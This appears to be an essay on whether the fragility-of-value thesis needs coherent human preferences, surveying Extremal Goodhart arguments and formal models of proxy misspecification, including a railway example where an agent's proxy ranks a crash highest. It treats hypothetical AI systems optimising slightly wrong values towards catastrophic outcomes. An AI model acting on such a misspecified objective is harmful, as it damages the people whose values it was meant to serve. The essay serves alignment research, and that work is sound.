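# Does the fragility of value presuppose coherent human values?

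## The two theses and what it means for values to be coherent

The fragility of value is the thesis that if a very powerful system strongly optimises for slightly wrong values, the outcome will be nearly worthless by the right values. Writers usually pair it with the complexity of value, the thesis that human values have no short description, so a few simple rules cannot capture them. Both come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and people who think a highly capable artificial intelligence (AI) would be dangerous by default often rely on them.

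Both theses treat "human values" as the name of one thing, which it may not be. People choose differently from one day to the next, find some pairs of options impossible to rank, and disagree with each other about what matters. The fragility thesis seems especially vulnerable to this problem, because values can be slightly wrong only relative to the right values, and it is unclear what those are if "human values" refers to nothing definite.

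If the fragility of value requires human values to form one definite target, then the incoherence of people's preferences removes a main reason to expect disaster from an almost-right AI. If it doesn't, that incoherence makes the problem worse, because designers have no exact target to aim at, and getting values slightly wrong would still lose nearly everything.

### What Yudkowsky claimed

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claimed that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system that reliably inherits the details of human morals and "metamorals" (roughly, the standards by which people judge and revise their morals). He was answering someone who would happily hand the future to minds nothing like ours and who thinks it provincial to object. Yudkowsky expected a good future to contain beings whose pleasures no present person could empathise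 with, but he thought only minds with an interest in producing such a future would produce it. A paperclip maximiser, his stock example of an AI with an alien goal, takes whichever action leads to the most paperclips and does not create anything wonderful as a by-product.

Yudkowsky then imagines minds that have almost all of human value but lack one part. A mind without boredom would replay a single highly optimised experience forever. A mind that kept the feelings humans enjoy, but not the idea that feelings should answer to something real, would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A mind that did not value subjective experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky did not know whether this was possible.

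In a companion essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky explained why one would expect repetition from a superintelligence. Any efficient agent explores for a while, since it might find a better method. As the search yields less and less, the agent shifts its resources to the best method it has found and uses that one over and over. Humans want a steady trickle of novelty for its own sake, even when exploring no longer turns up better methods, and efficiency alone would not give an agent that desire.

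Yudkowsky claimed that more than one possible omission would by itself destroy all value, but he did not think every omission would. "Not every single blow will shatter all value," he wrote. In the boredom essay he named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the qualities whose loss would eliminate most of the future's expected value, and added that humans might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just those few. This suggests that values could differ from ours along many other dimensions and still produce a future we would be glad of.

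The wording is bolder in Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value*, a wiki page that other people also edited. Suppose an exact specification of worthwhile happiness is 1,000 bytes long. As it is mutated, the value that the corresponding AI creates "falls off rapidly", so an AI with 950 of the bytes may create 0% of the value rather than 95%. This goes further than the 2009 essay, since it seems to cover any small change to the text and not just a few named losses. But the page uses an old example, in which the AI understands everything about a good life except that someone must be conscious to live it. That example shows that losing some sets of fifty bytes could destroy all the value, but it gives no reason to think that losing most sets would.

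The best-known illustration is in *Complexity of value*, an earlier reference page on the wiki of the discussion site LessWrong. Dialling nine digits out of ten correctly does not connect you to a person 90% similar to your friend. The analogy shows that partial correctness need not bring partial success, but it also assumes that your friend has exactly one telephone number.

Yudkowsky's academic version of the argument is more careful about the role of human values. *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), a short conference paper, argues that "Friendly AI", the problem of making sure that a self-improving AI turns out well, has a solution but not a simple one. It recommends learning and inheriting human values in detail "as a basis for further normalization and reflection". The title of the longer paper behind it states the thesis that complex value systems are required to realize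 valuable futures. On this wording, present human values are a starting point. Yudkowsky was not claiming that people already have a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes they prefer, so a critic cannot refute him just by pointing out that they don't. It remains an open question whether the further normalisation would reach a definite result.

### Complexity, fragility and orthogonality

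The LessWrong Wiki states the complexity thesis in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. A million alternating zeros and ones have low Kolmogorov complexity because a one-line program prints them all. The thesis is that no comparably short program captures what people care about.

The main example is a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, justice, adventure and peace. Yudkowsky has a test for proposals to reduce this list to fewer values, such as the proposal that freedom matters only because it makes people happier. He asks what a very powerful optimiser would do if it optimised only for the supposed underlying value. A weak happiness optimiser might well give people a little more freedom, but a powerful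 one would find something more effective and end up with a large number of brains set to maximum happiness. Anyone who finds that horrifying does not value freedom merely as a means to happiness.

He also offers a weaker argument, based on counting. He says that fewer than one in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes will compress to 990 bytes, so we should expect attempts to compress human values to fail too. (The true fraction is far smaller, about one in $10^{24}$, because saving ten bytes means saving eighty bits.) But this argument applies to strings picked at random, and human values were not, so a short rule could in principle lie behind them. The LessWrong Wiki gives a better reason to doubt that such a rule exists, which is that natural selection turned various pressures into separate drives that keep running without reference to reproduction or any other common purpose. That does not prove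 that values are complex, but it removes the reason to expect them to be simple.

The thesis also has a practical restriction, because Yudkowsky denies only that there is a short description of value that anyone could acceptably use. He imagines a tiny program that picks out what is valuable by re-running whole evolutionary histories, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until one resembles humanity. He rules it out because it would take impossible amounts of computing power and do terrible things to the species it created.

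Fragility is sensitivity to error, and something can be fragile without being complex, or complex without being fragile. A ten-digit telephone number is short but fragile, because one wrong digit connects you to someone else. A photograph of a face takes millions of bits but is robust, because friends will still recognise the person if you scramble a tenth of the pixels. So a proof that human values need a long description would leave open whether small errors in the description are ruinous. That needs a separate argument, which usually relies on the strength of the optimiser. In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the general lesson that readers take from Yudkowsky as "extreme optimization for a slightly-wrong utility function" tending to end somewhere valueless or horrible. The word "extreme" is important because the argument depends on how strongly the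 function is optimised, which the telephone example leaves out.

Fragility also concerns how much value is lost if we miss the target, as distinct from how likely we are to miss it. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, defends a related view it calls "no easy eutopia", on which only a narrow range of likely futures captures most of the achievable value unless people make serious, coordinated efforts to promote the best outcomes. It warns against concluding from this that great futures are very unlikely. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because designers aimed at flight.

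The orthogonality thesis, formulated by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom allowed some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a self-modifying mind with an urgent desire to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. He also noted that the thesis is about which combinations are possible, not how hard it would be to build an AI with a chosen goal.

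Orthogonality is a reason to doubt that a smart enough AI will arrive at good goals unaided. Complexity is a reason to doubt that those goals can be written down in a few lines, and fragility is a reason to doubt that a rough version would be good enough. Of the three theses, only orthogonality is clearly unaffected by worries about human incoherence, since a paperclip maximiser would be possible whatever people's preferences were like, even if there had never been any people.

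### What coherence requires

A person's values are coherent if their preferences are complete and consistent enough for one utility function to represent them. Decision theorists have worked out the conditions this requires, and ordinary people violate each of them in everyday life.

**Completeness** says that for any two outcomes, a person prefers one, prefers the other, or is indifferent. A woman might have two job offers, one as a nurse near her parents and one with a touring orchestra, and be unable to say which is better. If she were indifferent, adding £500 to the nursing salary should make her prefer that job, but she still can't say which is better. Her preferences are incomplete because she neither prefers one job nor is indifferent between them. A utility function needs completeness because it gives every outcome a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

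**Transitivity** is the condition that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A man looking for a flat might prefer A to B for the shorter commute, B to C because it is quieter, and C to A because it is cheaper. Each comparison is reasonable on its own, but no assignment of numbers to the flats satisfies $u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A)$.

With a finite number of outcomes, these two conditions are all one needs. Let $u(x)$ be the number of outcomes that $x$ is at least as good as. Completeness guarantees that every comparison in the count has an answer, transitivity guarantees that a better outcome gets a higher count, and the result is a utility function. (Infinite sets of outcomes need a further technical condition.)

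Redescribing the flat-hunter's options can make his choices fit a utility function, but that function doesn't help the fragility thesis. Readers of *Value is Fragile* argued about almost the same point. One of them claimed that a utility function can reproduce any behaviour that a computer can. Wei Dai, in a comment under the essay, replied with a program that picks A from A and B, B from B and C, and C from C and A. Others answered that "taking A when offered A and B" can count as an outcome in its own right and be given high utility. This method works for any behaviour, so the resulting function no longer shows which outcomes are worth having, and fragility is a claim about the worth of whole futures.

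**Independence** concerns gambles. If a person prefers gamble $L$ to gamble $M$, she should still prefer $L$ when a chance $1-p$ of some third thing, the same on both sides, dilutes each of them:

$$L \succ M \;\Rightarrow\; pL + (1-p)N \,\succ\, pM + (1-p)N.$$

Many people would choose a guaranteed weekend in Lisbon over an 80% chance of a fortnight in Tokyo. If the choice is instead between a 25% chance of Lisbon and a 20% chance of Tokyo, the same people may well switch to Tokyo, since the odds now look similar and Tokyo is the better prize. But the second choice is just the first with a one-in-four draw added before it. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first choice requires $u(\text{Lisbon}) > 0.8\,u(\text{Tokyo})$ and the second requires $0.25\,u(\text{Lisbon}) < 0.2\,u(\text{Tokyo})$, which is the same inequality reversed.

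We can measure utility on a scale where the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the person is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. A mild assumption called continuity ensures that such a probability always exists. Independence lets us replace each outcome in a more complicated gamble with its equivalent gamble, so the utility of the whole is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

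The resulting utilities have no natural zero. Setting the worst outcome at 0 was a convention, and any other outcome could have been used, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit put their zeros at different temperatures. So when Yudkowsky speaks of an AI creating 0% of the value, he needs both coherent preferences and a decision about which outcome is worth nothing. A universe with nobody in it is the obvious candidate, but it doesn't follow from the axioms.

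### Where human values fall short

Some early proponents of the complexity of value also accepted that human preferences are incoherent. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm (2012) hold that human values are complex and hard to specify, and that people violate the axioms of utility theory, for example by choosing differently when the same options are worded differently. They see a danger in this incoherence. They argue that a powerful machine built to satisfy human desires could not create a world that caters to incoherent ones, and might rewrite the desires instead because that would be easier.

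One problem is that a single person's preferences may be inconsistent or incomplete. Kaj Sotala argues in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that the standard concept of preference does not adequately define human values. Peter Eckersley points out in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that utility functions run into difficulty when someone has several independent objectives that do not reduce to one another. The goods on Frankena's list are objectives of this kind. Their plurality makes complexity plausible, but it also makes it doubtful that a person's preferences are complete. If friendship and knowledge really are separate goods with no common measure, there may be no fact about how much of one makes up for the loss of the other.

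A person's values may also be undefined for outcomes unlike any she has met. Yudkowsky describes an imaginary exchange in which an AI tries to learn what worthwhile happiness is. It proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs receiving high rewards, then a brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a human in a simulated world. Each correction raises a question that the previous answers did not settle. He takes this to show that the full specification is long. Some of the questions might also have no answer until somebody makes one up.

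His treatment of boredom gives some support to that second reading. He says people should never tire of breathing but should tire of playing one level of *Super Mario Brothers* forever, so the demand for novelty must belong somewhere between low-level life processes and high-level activities like thinking. He grants that the actual emotion probably doesn't work this way, and says he is mainly concerned with how boredom *should* work in the long run. A commenter asked whether this was the human concept of boredom or just Eliezer's, since many people are content to keep winning in the same way year after year.

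People's values also differ from person to person, which would be a problem even if each person's values were perfectly coherent. Carlsmith remarks that a fair number of people, including some of his friends, endorse the repeated bliss and the experience machines that Yudkowsky considers worthless.

Yudkowsky would reply by appealing to values on reflection, meaning what a person would value after an idealised process of learning, thinking and resolving contradictions. On his wiki page, he concedes that nobody can establish complexity definitively without first settling on a metaethics (an account of what moral claims are about), and he suggests reflective equilibrium, the state in which someone's principles and particular judgements no longer conflict. Muehlhauser and Helm favour the same approach, but they acknowledge that it leaves open whose values to start from, and whether anyone can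 extract a coherent set from a human brain such that reflection leads to a unique result. If reflection does lead everyone to the same values, those are the values the fragility thesis is about. Otherwise, the same problems remain after reflection.

If human values have gaps and conflicts, the fragility thesis might hold, weaken, or lose its meaning. It holds if an AI with almost the right values produces something nearly worthless however we fill the gaps and resolve the conflicts. It weakens if some futures that are bad according to one precise utility function turn out to be acceptable, or merely hard to compare, once we allow other ways of making human values precise. It loses its meaning if nothing determines which values are the right ones, because then nothing determines how close the AI came to them or how much value was lost.

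The answer may depend on which claim we mean, since "a few particular omissions would ruin everything" is much weaker than "almost any small mutation would". It may also depend on the case, since a universe with no conscious beings is very different from a civilisation that tires of its games somewhat later than we would.

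## What counts as a near miss, and what the formal models assume

Yudkowsky's examples compare an AI's values with human ones, but the main argument for fragility doesn't rely on anything special about humans or AIs. Carlsmith notes that there is no obvious limit to which differences in values the argument covers. In its general form, the thesis is that when two value systems differ slightly, a future optimised intensely for one will be low in value according to the other.

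One of the two value systems steers the future, so it must be definite enough to be maximised, and it is unclear what maximising contradictory preferences would mean. The other is used only to judge the result. To judge a future nearly worthless, a person must be able to compare it with other futures, but she might be able to do that without a utility function. Whether fragility presupposes coherent human values therefore depends on how much the arguments for fragility require of the person judging.

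### Extremal Goodhart

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Extremal Goodhart is a version of this about extreme values. A proxy (the value function an AI actually pursues, which resembles the intended one but is not identical to it) may go along with the real target in ordinary cases, while the correlation breaks down where the proxy is very high. Carlsmith says this is the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for fragility. His reconstruction goes roughly like this:

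1. The proxy is similar enough to the true utility function for the two to be correlated within a limited range of options.
2. An extreme optimiser searches much harder, over a much larger range.
3. In the larger range, the correlation breaks down.
4. So the fact that an outcome has the highest possible proxy score tells you nothing about its true utility. You should expect the average true utility of an outcome picked at random. If $U$ is the true utility and $V$ is the proxy, then $\mathbb{E}[U \mid V = \max V] = \mathbb{E}[U]$.
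5. An outcome picked at random, such as a random arrangement of matter and energy, is worth almost nothing.

Suppose you choose your holidays by hours of sunshine. This works fairly well among British seaside towns. If you search the whole planet, you end up in the middle of a desert, and if you search the solar system, you end up much closer to the sun. You do like sunshine, but the sunniest place has nothing else you want from a holiday, and you would do about as well by picking a point in the solar system at random.

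Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is airtight, because it needs a much fuller account of when and why the correlation breaks down. Step 4 also requires the correlation to vanish, not just weaken. If some of it survives at the extremes, the outcome that scores highest on the proxy will be better than a random one, perhaps much better. And the argument averages over all possible outcomes, so it needs a true utility for each and some way of picking one at random. It isn't obvious what it means to pick a random future, whereas picking a random point in the solar system is easy.

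There is some evidence that such correlations weaken. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who observes that moral theories mostly agree about everyday cases like theft and charity but recommend very different things when pushed far enough. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth mentions experiments in which Gao and colleagues (2023) trained AI systems to maximise a simplified model of the reward. True performance rose for a while and then fell, but that is a much weaker result than a fall to the average of everything possible.

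The argument is also ambiguous about how much optimisation it needs. *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law*, a post about whether optimising for misspecified goals would cause human extinction, distinguishes two claims. The weaker is that every slightly wrong goal becomes dangerous at some amount of optimisation, which could differ from goal to goal. The stronger is that a single amount of optimisation is dangerous for every slightly wrong goal. Under the weaker claim, goals closer to the right one could take more optimisation to do any damage, and a very good approximation might take more than any real system could apply.

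### How wrong is slightly wrong?

Carlsmith repeats a point from Katja Grace, an AI researcher, that Yudkowsky's examples are quite specific kinds of "slightly different" values. Yudkowsky removes boredom or consciousness entirely. An AI that learned its values from a large amount of data would probably make other kinds of mistake.

Sceptics illustrate this with faces. A written description of a human face might leave out the nostrils, and a picture that followed it exactly would look horrible. But machine learning systems learn to produce faces without an exact specification, and most of the faces are convincing even though what the systems have learned is slightly wrong. If an AI learned human values in a similar way, its favourite future might be one we would recognise as wonderful, even if it fell short of the best we could have imagined.

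The usual reply is that producing a face is different from maximising a score. An image generator produces typical examples of what it learned, which are close to its training data, whereas a strong optimiser would look for the image with the highest possible score for being a face. When researchers search for images that most strongly activate part of an image-recognition network, and do nothing to keep the images natural, they tend to get noise and strange high-frequency patterns. So the faces are evidence about how well machines learn, not about what happens when a system maximises what it has learned, which is the subject of the fragility thesis. Still, the sceptics' example suggests a way to avoid the problem. An AI that produced typical good actions, as a generator produces typical faces, might never reach the extremes where the correlation breaks down.

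Some researchers treat fragility as a measure of how much worse the outcome gets when an AI's values change a little and the rest of the system stays fixed, including how hard the AI optimises and whether people can correct it later. The same flawed values could ruin everything if one AI maximises them with nobody able to intervene, but do modest damage in a society that corrects its mistakes faster than the AI's influence grows. On this view, nobody can say whether value is fragile without first describing the process that turns values into outcomes.

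Other researchers think we are missing a measure of distance between sets of values. Two sets might seem nearly identical to a person but be far apart in the AI's internal representation, or the reverse, so "slightly different" has no clear meaning until we say how we are measuring the difference. The two views are compatible, since we need a measure of distance to say how big a mistake is and a description of the optimiser to say what it leads to.

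*Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research note, gives two contrasting examples. Putting a minus sign in front of a utility function changes its description by about one bit, but an AI that maximises the result will produce the worst possible outcome. If the values have a smooth, bowl-like shape (the note uses a convex loss function), a small change to the parameters moves the best outcome only slightly. Suppose the only thing that matters about a room is its temperature, and the loss is the square of its distance from 20 degrees. An AI that takes the ideal to be 20.5 degrees will set the room to 20.5, and the loss will be 0.25. The loss stays this small however powerful the AI is, because its target is close to ours.

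There is also a simple guarantee for one measure of distance. Let $f$ be the true value function and $g$ the proxy, and suppose that they never differ by more than $\varepsilon$ on any outcome. Let $x_f$ be the best outcome according to $f$ and $x_g$ the best according to $g$. Then

$$f(x_g) \;\geq\; g(x_g) - \varepsilon \;\geq\; g(x_f) - \varepsilon \;\geq\; f(x_f) - 2\varepsilon.$$

The outer steps use the closeness of the two functions, and the middle step holds because $x_g$ maximises the proxy. So even perfect optimisation of the proxy loses at most $2\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is a hundredth of the gap between the best outcome and the worst, we lose at most a fiftieth of that gap. By this measure of distance, value isn't fragile. But the guarantee is hard to get, because someone would have to rule out large disagreements on every possible outcome, including those nobody has imagined.

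### Leaving out something people care about

Formal models of fragility start from weaker kinds of closeness. *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, a 2020 paper by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, models an AI whose proxy ignores something people care about, which is the kind of mistake in Yudkowsky's examples. As Neth presents their model, a state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that matters, such as happiness or beauty. Each feature has a lowest possible value, and resources are limited, so we can't have as much as we like of everything. True utility goes up when any feature goes up, but the proxy depends on only some of them.

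Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that when the AI maximises its proxy, every feature left out of the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the AI could lower it and use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy score, so the score couldn't have been at its maximum.

This doesn't yet show that things get worse overall. Neth gives an example with two features, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, both at least zero. True utility is $x + y$, and the feasible states are those where $2^x + 2^y \leq 20$, so each extra unit of a feature uses up more of the limit than the last. The best state has 3.32 units of each, for a true utility of 6.64. An AI that maximises only happiness ends up with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, so true utility is 4.25.

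Whether that is a loss depends on where we start. If we start with 3 units of each, the AI can use spare resources to raise happiness to 3.58 without reducing beauty, and true utility rises from 6 to 6.58. To raise happiness further, it has to give up beauty, and true utility falls to 4.25. But if we start with 2 units of each, true utility rises from 4 to 4.25, so even this very crude proxy leaves us slightly better off.

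To get a stronger result, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called Compactness. Roughly, it requires that trading one feature for another indefinitely will eventually push true utility below any level you choose. If Compactness holds, then for any proxy and any level of utility, there is an ignored feature for which true utility ends up at or below that level if the feature's minimum is low enough.

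Neth has two objections to this. First, the minimum might not be low enough, as in the example where we start with 2 units of each and the floor under beauty protects us. Second, Compactness rules out every utility function with a lower limit, even though proxies can fail when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

He proposes two other conditions. **Minimal Balance** requires that in the best feasible states, at least one of the ignored features is above its minimum. If it holds, maximising the proxy will never lead to a best state. **Actual Balance** requires that some ignored feature is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state where that feature is at its minimum is worse than today. If it holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves us worse off than doing nothing. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. Publishing more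 papers that are each a bit less significant might be an improvement, but no number of papers would make up for their having no significance at all.

These conditions differ in how much they assume about our values. Compactness requires a utility function, though the choice of zero and unit doesn't matter. Actual Balance requires only a ranking from better to worse, and Neth adds that this ranking need not be complete. Minimal Balance requires even less, because it depends only on which states are best.

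Part of the argument for fragility works for people who don't have a utility function. Someone might be unable to say how much knowledge makes up for the loss of a friendship, but be sure that any world without friendship would be worse than the present one. If an AI's proxy leaves out friendship, and maximising the proxy reduces friendship to its minimum, they will be worse off by their own standards. This only shows that the outcome is worse than the status quo, whereas Yudkowsky claims that it would be nearly worthless. To say how much we lose, Neth has to subtract one utility from another, and the result is meaningless if we can only rank the states. In his example, the AI's favourite state has 2.39 less utility than the best state, and 1.75 less than a starting point with 3 units of each.

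Neth also objects that the model covers only "subset proxies", which leave out some features. A proxy might instead include every feature but weigh them wrongly, for example by counting two features equally when one should count for more. Or it might track something we don't care about that usually goes along with what we do care about. He still thinks subset proxies are worth studying, because we often use proxies when we can't measure everything that matters. But an AI that learned its values from human data might be more likely to give friendship a strange weight than to leave it out.

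### Proxies that pass a test

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, imagine researchers who train a powerful agent, check that its value function $g$ is close enough to the human value function $f$, and then let it optimise the world. Each function gives a number to every state of the world. The question is whether any disastrous $g$ could pass the check.

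They model an optimiser as something that shifts probability towards the states that $g$ scores highly. A number $k$ represents its power. At $k = 0$ nothing changes, and as $k$ grows without limit, all the probability moves to states at or near the maximum of $g$. One example is the Boltzmann optimiser. If state $x$ has probability $p(x)$ to begin with, the optimiser changes this to

$$\frac{p(x)\,e^{k g(x)}}{\sum_y p(y)\,e^{k g(y)}}.$$

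Cross and colleagues call a proxy catastrophic if, in the limit, the expected human value falls to that of the worst state. The definition is demanding because this must happen for every optimiser and every starting distribution. A proxy is $\eta$-catastrophic if the expected human value ends up no higher than $\eta$.

Their simplest model has a finite number of states, and the check is that $f$ and $g$ differ on at most a fraction $\beta$ of them. They illustrate it with a railway junction where an agent controls two switches and two trains are approaching. The people in charge would like both trains to go straight on. A turn slows a train down, and if both trains turn, they crash. The first two columns of numbers below are from the paper. The others are calculated with the Boltzmann formula, assuming that all four states start out equally likely.

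| State | Human value | Agent's value | Probability at $k=0$ | At $k=10$ | At $k=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight on | 0.9 | 0.9 | 25% | 25.9% | 0.7% |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 25% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 25% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 | 25% | 70.4% | 99.3% |
| Expected human value | | | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.006 |

The agent values three of the four states exactly as the humans do. But it wrongly values the fourth, a crash, above the others, so the more power it has, the more likely a crash becomes.

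This example generalises. If humans consider no state perfect ($f$ is always below 1) and don't value all states equally, then a catastrophic proxy can pass the check if and only if $\beta$ is at least $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of states. This means the check allows at least one disagreement. With four states, one disagreement is a quarter of the states. With ten switches, there are 1,024 states, so an agent could agree with us about 99.9% of them and still be catastrophic.

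When some states are perfect, a proxy has to be wrong about more states to be catastrophic. Suppose the humans and the agent had each given 1.0 to the state where both trains go straight on. The agent would then be indifferent between that state and the crash, and some optimisers would choose the safe state. To be catastrophic, the proxy would also have to undervalue the safe state, making it wrong about two states out of four. In general, if $f$ takes at least three different values and there are $P$ perfect states, a catastrophic proxy can pass if and only if $\beta$ is at least $(P+1)/N$.

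The junction also shows that whether the agent's values are a near miss depends on how we measure distance. They are a near miss if we count the states on which the agent and the human disagree, but they are as wrong as possible if we measure the largest disagreement, since the human value of the crash is 0 and the agent's is 1. The $2\varepsilon$ guarantee is useless here because $\varepsilon$ is the full length of the scale.

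Cross and colleagues also model a world that varies continuously along some number of dimensions. The value functions are continuous, and each gives 0 to some state and 1 to another. A proxy $g$ passes the check if the probability that it differs from the value function $f$ by more than a tolerance $\alpha$ on a sampled state is less than $\beta$. For any $f$, and however small $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are, there is a catastrophic proxy that passes.

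The proof builds such a proxy from $f$. It first cuts off the highest and lowest values slightly, staying within the tolerance, so that no state scores close to 0 or 1. It then adds a thin spike that rises to 1 at a state humans consider the worst possible, and another that falls to 0 somewhere else, so that the proxy uses the whole scale. The two functions differ by more than $\alpha$ only inside the spikes, which can be as thin as we like. For example, if the world has one dimension, the researchers sample evenly, and $\beta$ is 0.01, then two spikes that are each 0.004 wide will pass. The top of the upward spike is the proxy's only maximum, so a powerful enough optimiser will choose the state that humans consider worst.

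Cross and colleagues admit that this proxy isn't "particularly natural". It does look very contrived in one dimension, but in many dimensions a region can be tiny by volume without being narrow. In a 100-dimensional unit cube, a ball of radius 0.4 takes up less than one part in $10^{79}$ of the volume. So a proxy could be badly wrong across a wide region, rise gently towards the worst state, and still pass almost any check based on random sampling. This doesn't settle whether training would produce such a proxy.

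### The right attributes with the wrong weights

Cross and colleagues also study one of the kinds of proxy that Neth found missing from the earlier model. In this model, human value depends on several attributes and goes up with each of them. The agent's value function goes up with exactly the same attributes, but it may trade them off at different rates. (The attributes could be the interests of different people, in which case the problem is how to weigh people against each other.)

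The result depends on the Pareto frontier, which is the set of possible states where you can't get more of one attribute without giving up some of another. When the possible amounts of each attribute are bounded, an $\eta$-catastrophic proxy of this kind exists if and only if some state on the frontier has a human value of $\eta$ or less.

One direction of the proof is easy. An agent that wants more of every attribute won't stop at a state where it could gain more of one without losing any of another, so it always ends up on the frontier. If every state on the frontier is good, the agent can't do badly. Cross and colleagues prove the harder direction by constructing, for any state on the frontier, a value function that increases with every attribute and has its only maximum at that state. So if there is a terrible state on the frontier, an agent maximizing some proxy that includes everything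 we care about will choose it.

Their example is an agent that runs a restaurant and has learned to care about how many meals it serves and how satisfied its customers are. It can buy better ingredients and serve fewer meals, or buy worse ingredients and serve more. At one end of the frontier, the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and nobody enjoys them. A proxy can value satisfaction and still prefer that outcome to all others.

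But this theorem is about the worst possible weights, and a moderate mistake may reduce true utility only slightly. In Neth's example, true utility is lowest at the two ends of the frontier, where there is all happiness and no beauty or all beauty and no happiness. At both ends it is 4.25. If the AI counts happiness twice as much as beauty, it chooses 3.74 units of happiness and 2.74 of beauty, and true utility is 6.47, only 0.17 below the maximum. If it counts happiness ten times as much, true utility is 5.05. It gives up beauty altogether only if it counts happiness at least nineteen times as much.

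This robustness comes from the shape of the frontier. In Neth's example, each extra unit of one feature means giving up more of the other than the last unit did, so even a biased optimiser chooses a mixture. If happiness and beauty traded off one for one at every point, an AI that counted happiness 1% more than beauty would choose happiness alone, which would be a disaster for anyone who badly wants some of both. So when the list of attributes is right, fragility depends on what the world can produce as well as on values.

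For a proxy of this kind to be fully catastrophic, the state it chooses must also be the worst state by human standards. That requires a state on the frontier such that every other possible state is better than it in some way and worse in another. Cross and colleagues think such cases are possible but not very natural, and they think the same of cases where no proxy of this kind does any damage.

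### Possible and likely catastrophes

Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but acknowledge that they don't show training would produce one. They expect that if the check is strict, the most natural proxies that pass it will be well aligned with humans. Any estimate of how likely a catastrophe is depends heavily on the probability we assign to each possible proxy.

The results are weaker than the thesis in another way. Yudkowsky suggests on his wiki page that most small mutations of the right values would be ruinous, whereas the theorems show only that at least one of the value functions that pass a given check is ruinous under enough optimisation. This is a good reason not to treat a passed check as proof of safety, but we can infer little from it about a typical near miss.

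They are also theorems about unlimited optimisation. Neth's results are about the long run too, and he points out that we can't say how soon a proxy will fail without further assumptions about how the optimisation proceeds. Cross and colleagues conclude that AI designers should limit how hard their systems optimise, and they mention quantilizers, which pick an action from the top few per cent instead of the very best. If a spike covers a millionth of the available actions, a quantilizer picking uniformly at random from the top 1% has a one in 10,000 chance of landing on it, while a perfect maximiser is certain to.

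### What the models assume about human values

All of these models rank outcomes by a single standard, which in most of them is a utility function. This assumption matters even for the continuous theorem, which holds whatever the human value function $f$ is, because the catastrophic proxy depends on $f$. The spike is at the worst state according to $f$, and if we made human values precise in a different way, the worst state might be a different one. So the theorem doesn't show that one proxy would be catastrophic under every way of making our values precise.

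Several of the models also require human and AI values to share a scale. Otherwise, a difference of 0.1 between $f$ and $g$ would be meaningless. In their finite model, Cross and colleagues stipulate that 0 is the worst imaginable outcome and 1 the best, for both humans and the agent. In the continuous model, 0 and 1 are the worst and best states that the world can actually be in. The models that don't need a common scale define closeness more crudely, for example by whether the AI cares about the same attributes as we do.

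The table lists what each argument assumes about the values that judge the outcome, and what it counts as a near miss.

| Argument or model | One valuer? | A number for every state? | A best and a worst state? | A scale shared with the AI? | What counts as close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal Goodhart | One true utility function | Yes, to take an average | No | No | Correlation across ordinary options |
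| Omitted attribute, with Compactness | One utility function that settles all trade-offs | Yes | A best affordable state, but no lower limit on utility | No | The AI values some of the right attributes and ignores the rest |
| Omitted attribute, with Minimal Balance | One verdict on which states are best | No | A best state only | No | As above |
| Omitted attribute, with Actual Balance | One order, which may be incomplete | No | No, only comparisons with the present | No | As above |
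| Finite worlds | One value function | Yes | The scale has a top and a bottom, but no state has to reach them | Yes | The share of states on which the two functions differ |
| Continuous worlds | One continuous value function | Yes | Yes, some state scores 0 and another scores 1 | Yes | The probability that the two functions differ by more than a set tolerance |
| Right attributes, wrong weights | One value function that rises with every attribute | Yes | Upper and lower limits on value, because the attributes are bounded | No | The AI values all the right attributes, at any rate of exchange |

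## When one person's preferences are inconsistent or incomplete

Most of the models in the last section assume that whoever judges the future can give every state of the world a number. Real people's preferences may instead run in a circle or leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. Psychologists have argued since the 1960s about whether people really have circular preferences. How much such circles matter for fragility depends on whether they include only good outcomes or terrible ones too.

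### Do people's preferences run in circles?

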